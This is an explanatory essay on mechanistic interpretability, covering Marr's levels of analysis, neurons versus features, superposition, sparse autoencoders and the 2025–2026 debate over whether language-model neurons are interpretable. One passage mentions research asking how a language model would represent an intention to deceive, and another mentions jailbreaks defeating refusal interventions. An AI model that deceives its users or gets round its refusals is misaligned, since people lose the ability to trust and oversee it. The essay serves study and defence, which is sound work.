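# At what level should we describe what a neural network represents? Neurons, features, circuits, algorithms and beliefs

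## What is there to describe inside a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many layers of simple arithmetic. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which a training procedure sets, not a programmer. The people who make a large language model choose its architecture, its training text and the goal of training. They do not choose what each of the finished network's billions of numbers does, and they cannot find out just by reading them. Interpretability is the research field that tries to find out. One branch of it, mechanistic interpretability, examines the computation between input and output. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that it does so "at different levels of granularity".

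The same computation in a neural network can be described as millions of multiplications, as some neurons switching on, as a step that finds the subject of a sentence, and perhaps as a belief that the subject is plural. Researchers have to decide which of these to look for before they can build a tool to find it.

### One token's path through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The keys to the cabinet", "are" should be more probable than "is", because the subject is "keys", even though the last token, "cabinet", is a singular noun.

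A lookup table first turns the token into a vector, meaning an ordered list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers often use for experiments, the list has 768 entries. This vector is the embedding, and it starts off the residual stream: the running vector at each token position that the layers read from and add to. Each layer has an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each of these adds its output to the stream:

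new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the vector at "cabinet" is therefore the embedding plus everything the layers added. Setting aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues explain that this sum lets researchers split the final result into contributions from single components. But what a late layer adds still depends on what earlier layers added, so the contributions are not independent.

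Attention moves information between positions. Each attention module contains several heads, and each head computes three shorter vectors at every position, called the query, key and value. At "cabinet", the head takes the dot product of its query with the key at each position so far, divides by the square root of the vectors' length, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. It then averages the values using those weights, passes the average through one more matrix and adds the result to the stream. If a head puts most of its weight on the word "keys", and the value there carries the information that the noun is plural, the stream at "cabinet" will then carry that information too.

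The MLP works on each position separately. One matrix expands the vector (to 3,072 entries in GPT-2 small), a simple nonlinear function acts on each entry, and a second matrix shrinks the result back to size. Each of the 3,072 entries is a neuron. Its value is

a = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the incoming vector, w and b are numbers fixed in training, and σ is the nonlinear function, which in the original transformer replaces negative values with zero. The neuron then adds a times a fixed output vector to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at "cabinet" into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. If all has gone well, "are" beats "is".

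The residual stream, the queries and keys, the attention pattern and the neuron values are activations, which depend on the phrase and change if "keys" becomes "key". The lookup table, the matrices, w and b are weights, which are the same for every phrase. A finding about activations is therefore primarily about the inputs that researchers tested. The weights apply to all inputs, but researchers can rarely say what a single weight does. In experiments, overwriting an activation alters one run of the model, whereas editing a weight alters every later run that uses it.

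### The candidate units

The neuron is the smallest unit that researchers commonly try to interpret. Activation space is the space of all values that an activation vector could take. A direction is a fixed vector in that space, and it usually combines many neurons. The dot product of an activation vector with a direction measures how strongly that direction is present. A feature is a property or variable that whoever is describing the network takes it to represent, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural.

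Other candidates describe the network's machinery. A circuit is a subgraph of the computation, such as a few heads and neurons and the connections between them, that produces a particular behaviour. A weight component is one of several pieces that add up to the original weights, chosen so that only a few matter on any one input. An algorithm is a series of steps that the machinery carries out, such as finding the subject, checking whether it is singular or plural, and picking the matching verb. A belief is a state directed at a statement, such as "there are several keys". Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes, and whether a network has any is disputed.

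### What "feature" means

"Feature" causes the most trouble of these words, because papers published within a year of one another use it for different things. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), features are directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reserves the word for a unit of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025), a feature is a human-interpretable property that activations encode. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), apply the word to any subspace of a representation space, whether or not people can interpret it. They add that other researchers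 have used it for neurons, directions, dictionary elements and circuit nodes. Barez and colleagues call a structure in activation space a feature only if it predicts a concept and also has a causal effect on behaviour connected with that concept.

These definitions classify the same case differently. Suppose a dictionary entry activates on unrelated words, and removing it doesn't change the output. It is a feature by the coffee paper's definition, and Joshi and colleagues would also count it because its direction spans a subspace. Barez and colleagues would not, since it has no causal effect. The alignment survey's definition also excludes it because it doesn't correspond to an interpretable concept. The antibody paper defines a feature as a property rather than a part of a network, so no dictionary entry could be one. Any count of a model's features therefore depends on which of these definitions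 is used.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace the confusion to a missed distinction that philosophers make routinely, between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is what does the representing inside the network, such as a neuron's activity or a direction, and the content is what the vehicle stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment. The two are easy to mix up. The alignment survey defines features as directions, but its next sentence describes features as "represented by" neurons or combinations of neurons, which only makes sense if the feature is the content. In what follows, "feature" always means the content, and the vehicle is a neuron or a direction. An entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is called a latent, and it may not match any feature that the model uses.

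Researchers can ask what a model represents (for example, whether it keeps track of who its user is) without asking what in the network carries that content. The two questions require different methods.

### Two meanings of granularity

When researchers argue about the right granularity, they may disagree about how detailed a description should be. For example, "dog" and "greyhound" are features of the same kind at different levels of detail, and so are "plural subject" and "plural subject three words back". The researchers may instead disagree about whether to describe states (the values at some point in the computation), mechanisms (the parts that turn one state into another) or functions (what the whole transformation achieves).

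Whether to describe a network's states or its mechanisms is a separate choice from how much detail to give. A coarse description of a mechanism might be that an attention layer carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the verb's position. A finer one would name the head and the matrix entries involved. A list of states can also be made more detailed, for example by distinguishing greyhounds from other dogs, but it still won't describe a mechanism.

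Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, divide the field into "semantic interpretation", which studies what a model represents, and "algorithmic interpretation", which studies what operations it performs on those representations. A mechanism can also be explained in terms of neurons, circuits or whole modules. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, find that researchers usually choose among these arbitrarily, often because an earlier paper made the same choice.

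### Marr's three levels

The best-known scheme for sorting such descriptions comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* appeared in 1982. Marr illustrated it with a supermarket cash register.

The computational level covers what the device does and why. The register adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, splitting them into two piles and paying for each gives the same total, and buying an item and returning it comes to zero. Marr argues that these conditions make addition the right operation. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the device does it. The register might use Arabic numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum exceeds nine. With binary numerals, it would need different steps to get the same result. The implementation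 level covers the physical parts, which may be gears or transistors. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the register with very different hardware.

Marr thought these levels were only loosely connected, so that some facts need explaining at one level and not at another. The eye's physical machinery mostly explains the afterimage you see after staring at a light bulb. But when a line drawing of a cube seems to flip between two orientations, few people would be satisfied by an explanation that mentioned only nerve cells and not the two cubes the drawing could show.

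He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply the scheme to language models, using an example much like the cabinet keys. The claim that a model completes sentences grammatically is computational. The claim that it finds the subject, identifies its number and gives the verb the same number is algorithmic. The claim that a certain set of neurons encodes the subject's number is about implementation. They also ask about deception at each level: what counts as lying for a model, how it would represent the truth alongside an intention to deceive, and which heads and layers carry out the deception. They judge that most existing research addresses implementation and very little addresses the computational level.

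That neglected level can be productive. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the well-known fact that these models were trained to predict the next token. That fact lets researchers predict, without looking inside a model, that it should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where this ought not to matter. The paper describes a test in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in writing.

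Researchers disagree about Marr's middle level, which covers algorithms and representations. Ku and colleagues place neurons, circuits and sparse autoencoders at the implementation level, and look for algorithms mainly through behaviour, as psychologists do with people. Davies and Khakzar treat dictionary methods and circuit discovery as ways to reach the middle level. They argue that without some such interpretation, applying that level to a trained network is trivial, because the representations are the vectors and the algorithm is the forward pass, meaning all the arithmetic from input to output. That description is correct but uninformative. Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. The line is clear in a cash register because an engineer chose a procedure first and then built a machine to run it, but no one designed a language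 model that way.

A more basic objection is that Marr's levels are not levels of size, so going from neurons to circuits to the whole model does not mean going from implementation to computation. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, distinguish Marr's levels of analysis from levels of organisation, in which wholes sit above their parts. Craver (2015), in *Levels*, makes the same distinction, arguing that Marr's levels are three descriptions of one whole system and that the algorithm is not a component of the computation in the way that a receptor is a component of a synapse. A single attention head can therefore be described at all three of Marr's levels, and so can the model that contains it. Going from the head to the circuit changes what is being described but does not necessarily change the level of description. *Competence,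 Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, a post on a philosophy blog, criticises Marr's scheme for having no room for the many layers of mechanism nested inside one another in brains and computers.

Craver also gives an arithmetical example that applies to any attempt to interpret a network part by part. A device that subtracts is dividing if its inputs are logarithms, because the logarithm of a quotient is a difference of logarithms. So what a component computes depends on what surrounds it as well as on the arithmetic it performs.

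### What a description is for

These descriptions serve different purposes, which have different requirements. To explain a behaviour, a description has to show how organised parts produce it. Vilas and colleagues criticise many studies for locating a component that matters without specifying what it does. A description can predict behaviour with less detail, as the letter-counting test shows.

Changing a model requires evidence from interventions. Joshi and colleagues show what such evidence supports using the example of refusal, when a model declines a harmful request. If a classifier can tell from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, refusal is decodable at that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal. If overwriting those activations makes the model refuse, the intervention works under the conditions tested, but it may still fail on a new jailbreak, a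 prompt designed to get around the refusal. Barez and colleagues add that even a well-tested account of a mechanism does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour.

Certifying a model is the most demanding job, because the description must leave out nothing dangerous. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can show that a dangerous capability is present but not that it is absent, which is one of their main reasons for wanting to look inside a model. Williams and colleagues hold that the best way to divide up a network depends on the job, and that there need be no single true set of parts. That is easy to accept for explanation and control but harder for certification, because parts chosen for their usefulness in steering are not guaranteed to capture everything dangerous.

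## Can single neurons serve as the units?

Neurons are the obvious units to describe because a network already comes divided into them, so researchers don't have to train a second model to find them. If each neuron tracked one recognisable property, researchers could label the neurons one by one and use the labels to interpret the model's activity. In the early 2020s, most of the field came to think this was hopeless. In 2025 and 2026, several groups using better tools on newer models argued that it mostly works.

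### How neurons fell out of favour

Much of the early work used InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Many neurons in its early layers were easy to label, such as those that responded to curves at one angle. Neurons in the later layers were much harder to label. The best-known example is neuron 4e:55, which responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning it responds to several seemingly unrelated inputs. If most neurons are like this, a list of the active ones is a poor guide to what is in the picture.

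In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a car detector in InceptionV1 whose signal, one layer later, seemed to spread across a set of neurons that mostly detected dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it, and they called this superposition.

Single neurons looked less interpretable in language models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer language model on a rubric that went up to 14, and the median neuron got 0 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started, which used automated methods to explain neurons, found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Much of the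 field turned instead to the dictionaries learned by sparse autoencoders.

### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it by two conditions: the features' directions overlap, and a decoder (a function that reads the features back from the activations) can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Three features and two activation values are enough to show how this can happen.

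Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles. Three features can instead take directions 120 degrees apart:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

Each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features that are on. To read a feature back, take the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others, so every feature that is on lowers the other two readouts by half. This unwanted contribution is interference. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero, removes some of it:

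| Features on | Readouts | After the ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is on, the readout is perfect. When two are on, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are on, their directions cancel to zero.

Whether the packing pays depends on how often features are on together. Suppose each is on with probability p, independently of the others. The squared error is 0.5 when two features are on (0.25 for each) and 3 when all three are, so the average error is

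1.5p²(1 − p) + 3p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative is to give two features a dimension each, drop the third and always guess its average value, p. The average error is then p(1 − p). This equals the error from packing all three features when p = 1/3, and packing gives less error when the features are rarer. If each feature is on 1% of the time, dropping one gives about 65 times as much error as packing all three. Many properties of text, such as a mention of one particular bridge, are far rarer than that.

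Small networks trained on artificial data learn to represent more features than they have dimensions when the features are sparse, meaning rarely on. Shi and colleagues also show that recovering such features well depends heavily on a nonlinear step. When two features share a single dimension, a ReLU decoder recovers nearly all of their variance as they become rarer, while every linear decoder misses at least half.

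If the two activation values are two neurons, the first responds to all three features and the second responds to features 2 and 3. Both neurons are polysemantic, and the features they mix may have nothing in common except that they rarely occur together. The hypothesis was a serious problem for anyone labelling neurons because it implies that the pairing of cats with cars is an accident of training, and that another training run might have paired cats with teapots.

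A neuron can be polysemantic even without superposition. If two features in a two-neuron space point along the diagonals (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating the feature directions away from the neurons is enough to mix the neurons' responses.

### Circuits made of neurons

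Part of the case against neurons came from studies that compared sparse autoencoders with the entries of the MLP's final output rather than with its neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with the neurons themselves. The research organisation Transluce first released the work in November 2025.

They used Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about 459,000 MLP neurons, and sentence openings much like "The keys to the cabinet". After "The secretaries near the cars", for instance, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to that preference, kept the highest scorers and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average over a dataset. On held-out sentences about 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the preference. When they did the reverse, averaging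 out those 200 and leaving the rest alone, the preference almost disappeared. (They count a neuron once for each token position where it matters.)

Using neurons instead of MLP outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues think this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so the division into neurons matters to the computation, unlike the division of the output into entries. A better method of estimating contributions closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders. Neurons also avoid the error term that an autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction leaves, which nobody can interpret.

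In a second test, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city, without being told the state. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that handled the intermediate step from city to state, and changing those neurons' activations changed the model's answer.

A small circuit can be hard to interpret. The verb experiment shows that few neurons matter for choosing between two verb forms in sentences built from four templates. Each of these neurons could still respond to many unrelated things in other text.

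### The cat-and-car neuron revisited

In a 2026 essay, Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, returned to InceptionV1 and concluded that *Zoom In* had misread its main evidence for superposition. If the network had stored "car" in a combination of dog neurons, some later neuron should recover it from that combination, but Cammarata reports that none does. *Zoom In* showed no other circuit of this kind, and Cammarata knows of none published since.

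*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on the Chinese technology news site Leiphone, reports that the "dog" neurons actually detect things that face the camera and look the same on both sides. A car seen from the front fits that description as well as a dog does, and later layers send the signal on to separate car and dog circuits. The original label came from a method that synthesises the image a neuron responds to most strongly. InceptionV1's training set contains far more dogs than cars, and the synthesised images kept drifting towards dogs.

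Neuron 4e:55 also got a new label, and now looks like a detector of V shapes, which cat faces and the fronts of some cars share. This label covers cases that "cat or car" does not. Leiphone reports that pointed fox faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat also activate the neuron, while balls, wheels and round faces push its value in the opposite direction.

The retraining experiments are better evidence than the rereading of two examples, which could not settle the matter. Cammarata blames most of the mess in InceptionV1's late layers on flaws in its architecture, made worse by weak tools. In the original model, almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. After retraining at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, 99–100% of them were. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered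 broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and in the larger versions that neuron split into several for specific kinds. If a shortage of space caused arbitrary packing, the small versions should have been full of it. In the most extreme case that Leiphone describes, Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained from scratch. All ten were interpretable, and one did the work of ten separate curve detectors.

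These results count against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1, though the research team itself judged what counted as "interpretable". They transfer less easily to language models. An image classifier with about a thousand categories can save space by merging similar shapes, but a language model has to keep a very large number of rare facts apart and would give wrong answers if it merged two of them.

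### Recursive generalization

Some neurons do respond to things that look unrelated. For these, Cammarata proposes a process called recursive generalization, in which a neuron first detects one thing, then extends during training to related things, and then to things related to those. One language-model neuron began by detecting "iy", extended to "diy" and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw it respond only to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call it polysemantic.

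Under superposition, features share a neuron because they rarely occur together, whereas under recursive generalization they share it because each grew out of something similar, so the grouping carries information about what the network treats as alike. However, an inventive person can link almost any two things after the fact. Leiphone gives a chain that runs from rapeseed flowers to yellow things and round things, then to dogs in flower fields and finally to broccoli. Such a chain is only convincing if someone has watched the steps happen in that order during training. Cammarata says that watching them is now easier and that the pattern has held up everywhere he has looked.

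### The audit of Qwen3-32B

The essay's preliminary figures for language models come from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron in this kind of model multiplies two readings of the residual stream, so its value can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The audit treats the two signs, or poles, separately. About 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

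The figures depend on what counts as a single function, as Cammarata discusses at length. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that is one function or three is partly a matter of taste. The audit's software also made mistakes. It listed some unrelated functions for the *Titanic* neuron, but most were cases where the next word was "boat", which the software missed because it processed only the preceding text. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, considering only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

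The models, the tools and the criteria all changed between the 1.7% figure of 2023 and the 90% figure, so nobody can say how much of the rise is due to the models being cleaner.

The essay attracted much attention and some sharp criticism, which MIT Technology Review covered. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of that coverage, Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

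Potts's complaint was fair at the time, because the essay describes itself as a working hypothesis and the technical results on language models came later. Hilton's figure is compatible with the 90% because the two measure different things. Someone could have a correct label for nearly every neuron and still not know how the neurons combine to produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that some readers took the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

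Goodfire, which sells interpretability products, also has a commercial stake in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during those talks.

### Can a description predict a neuron?

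The technical results appeared on 10 November 2026 in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire. The paper studies another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts. A router picks a few of them for each token, and one shared expert runs on every token. The paper tests three ways in which neurons could have turned out to be useless.

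Tigges and colleagues tested whether individual neurons matter only in large groups by setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every forward pass. The model's loss, which measures its next-token prediction error, rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that they don't. Most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest activations, roughly the most positive 3% and the most negative 3%.

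Most neurons might have few enough roles for a short description to cover. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron on a given input and which later neurons use its output, then grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. A Colorado neuron, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

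The descriptions were also specific enough to predict neurons' activations. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron after running experiments on it. Using only that description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also estimate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Ablating a neuron (setting it to zero) damages its network's predictions, and putting the estimated values back repaired 73% of the repairable damage. A model could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

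The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text makes the test easy. The description "American states" would pass most of the time for the Colorado neuron, since most random passages mention no state. Near misses, such as passages about Utah, would be a harder test. False alarms are also a problem for neurons that rarely fire. If a description wrongly flags 5% of passages and the neuron fires on one passage in a thousand, there will be about fifty false alarms for every real case.

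The 73% figure is stronger evidence because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. But it covers only strong activations and measures the repair of damage from one neuron at a time, so it doesn't show how much the errors would build up if every neuron in a model ran on estimated values.

### A smaller share, a larger number

Less than three weeks later, another group tested the sparsity result on more models, using 23 open ones with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) took the 2.9% rise in loss as a fixed limit and measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to stay within it. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they have no experts and run every neuron on every token.

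In all four dense families, the share of neurons needed falls as the model grows. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token still rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

| Dense family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
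| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The group also questioned the headline figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Goodfire tested. Tigges and colleagues had left the shared expert untouched, so all of its neurons stayed on. If those neurons are counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with the 7.8% the paper reports for the other experts. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the figure to 12% for the same rise in loss.

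Another reason for doubt is that neurons in experts look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. A neuron in an expert that mostly receives numbers will appear to specialise in numbers. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so the objection may not apply there.

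The post's numbers limit how short an explanation can be, but they do not show that neurons are hard to read, despite the post's title. A model could need 286,000 neurons for a token and have a clear label for every one. (The group plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% claim.) Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons because they asked only why the model preferred one form of a verb to another. Keeping all of a model's predictions on ordinary text nearly intact takes hundreds or thousands of times as many. Neurons may therefore be a practical unit for explaining one decision, but a list that accounts for everything the model did on one token will be too long to read, even if every label is clear.

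### What a neuron receives and what it adds

Most attempts to label a neuron look at the inputs that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what the neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron looks polysemantic, and an automated description based on those inputs does not mention the name.

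Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This bears directly on superposition because a neuron's output vector is fixed. If the vector carried both "cat" and "car", the neuron would add both every time it fired, and other neurons would have to cancel the wrong one. The low figure suggests that this seldom happens.

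They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so facts seem to be spread over many of them. The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. So a fact may have no neuron of its own and still be readable from the neurons that contribute to it.

Even if the neurons are clean, superposition could still occur elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference for the network to compute reliably, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Another is that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In GPT-2 small, for example, 36,864 neurons across twelve layers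 all write to a stream with 768 dimensions, so their output vectors cannot all be at right angles.

The example with three features fits this picture well. Its two activation values are like the stream, in that features overlap in them. Each of its three readouts is a dot product followed by a ReLU, which is what a simple MLP neuron computes, and each stands for a single feature as long as only one feature is on at a time. So neurons can be interpretable even when features overlap in the stream they read from. Describing the contents of the stream itself still requires directions, which could be the neurons' output vectors or a dictionary learned from activations.

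## What is a feature, and is there one correct list of them?

An MLP layer comes divided into neurons, but the residual stream has no comparable units, so anyone labeling its contents has to choose directions. The main reason to expect good directions to exist is the linear representation hypothesis. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) gives a version in which a layer represents a set of features as a weighted sum of vectors, one for each feature. The stream at "cabinet" would then be the sum of some amount of a "plural subject" direction, some amount of a "furniture" direction, and a modest number of others.

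The weak form of the hypothesis is that many of the features a network represents are directions. There is plenty of evidence for this. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) cites work that found directions for the truth of a statement, positions in the board game Othello, and the latitude and longitude of places. The strong form is that everything the network represents is a direction. Lewis Smith argues against this in the 2024 post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The strong form implies that any mechanism in the model breaks down usefully into directions that each have a specific function, so a mechanism that doesn't break down this way is evidence against it. In a comment under the post, Smith adds that people can always rescue the hypothesis by using the word "feature" more vaguely.

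If the strong form is true, there should be a correct list of directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls such a list canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no entry breaks down into others). The main tool for finding such a list is the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

### How a sparse autoencoder makes its list

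An SAE takes in one activation vector x, such as the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream at one token. Its encoder multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a bias, and applies a nonlinear function that turns most of the results into zeros:

z = σ(W·x + b)

The result, z, is the sparse code. It has one entry for each latent in the dictionary, and there may be 16,384 latents or many more. None of the entries is negative, and only a few dozen are above zero. Each latent also has a fixed direction d of length 1. The decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, in proportion to their values, plus a constant vector c:

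x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together, typically on hundreds of millions of activations, to reduce the loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Many recent SAEs, known as TopK SAEs, have no penalty term and instead enforce sparsity directly by keeping the k largest entries of z and setting the rest to zero.

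Researchers choose the number of latents and the sparsity before training, but they don't specify which features the SAE should learn. The loss has no term for meaning or for how the model being studied later uses the activation. After training, a person or a language model reads the passages on which a latent is active and writes a label for it.

### Blue squares

The sparsity penalty can favour the wrong list even when a correct one exists. Suppose a network sees red and blue squares and circles, and represents "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" as four directions of length 1, all at right angles to each other. The activation for a blue square is then the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions.

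One dictionary has a latent for each colour and each shape. On a blue square, "blue" and "square" are both active with a value of 1, so the penalty is proportional to their sum, 2. Another has a latent for each combination. Its "blue square" direction lies halfway between blue and square, and the dot product of that direction with the activation for a blue square is √2 (about 1.41). The dot product is 0.71 for a blue circle or a red square, and 0 for a red circle. If the encoder doubles the dot product and subtracts 1.41, the result is 1.41 for a blue square and zero or less for everything else, so only one latent is active and the penalty is proportional to 1.41.

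Both dictionaries have four entries and rebuild every activation perfectly. Training favours the second because it has the lower loss. But the network represents colours and shapes separately, so none of the four combined latents matches a feature that it represents. "Blue square" accurately describes when that latent is active, but someone reading the list would not learn that the network separates colour from shape.

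Leask and colleagues use the case of three colours and three shapes to show how the size of the dictionary matters. A dictionary of six latents has room for one latent per colour and one per shape, but not for one per combination. With nine latents, it can give each combination its own latent, and the sparsity penalty favours doing so. Making the dictionary bigger can therefore turn a correct list of features into an incorrect one.

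### What changes when the dictionary grows

A latent in a small dictionary often corresponds to several narrower latents in a larger one. Researchers call this feature splitting. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), part of Anthropic's early work on SAEs, introduced the term. In that paper, a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, became three latents in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits, and one for passages that encoded ordinary text.

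Splitting alone would be compatible with a canonical list, because the small dictionary could be a coarse summary of it. To find out what larger dictionaries add, Leask and colleagues moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, which they call stitching. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 small. For each latent in a larger SAE, they found the nearest neighbour in a smaller one by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Latents with a neighbour above 0.7 mostly repeated something the smaller SAE already had, so adding them made its reconstruction worse until the researchers removed the old version. Latents without such a neighbour usually improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller SAE had missed something.

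Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 have no close neighbour in the smallest. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest latents in the smallest SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. Where this latent is active, the smallest SAE's average error is 3.29, compared with 2.52 for the larger one. The gap is narrower elsewhere (2.70 against 2.23). Smaller dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and nothing in the experiments suggests a size at which new latents stop appearing.

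Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE to rebuild the 49,152 directions in one large SAE's dictionary, instead of activations. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity, and words that begin with a capital E. To test whether such breakdowns made sense, the researchers showed GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the labels of the parts and asked which of five latents they came from. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

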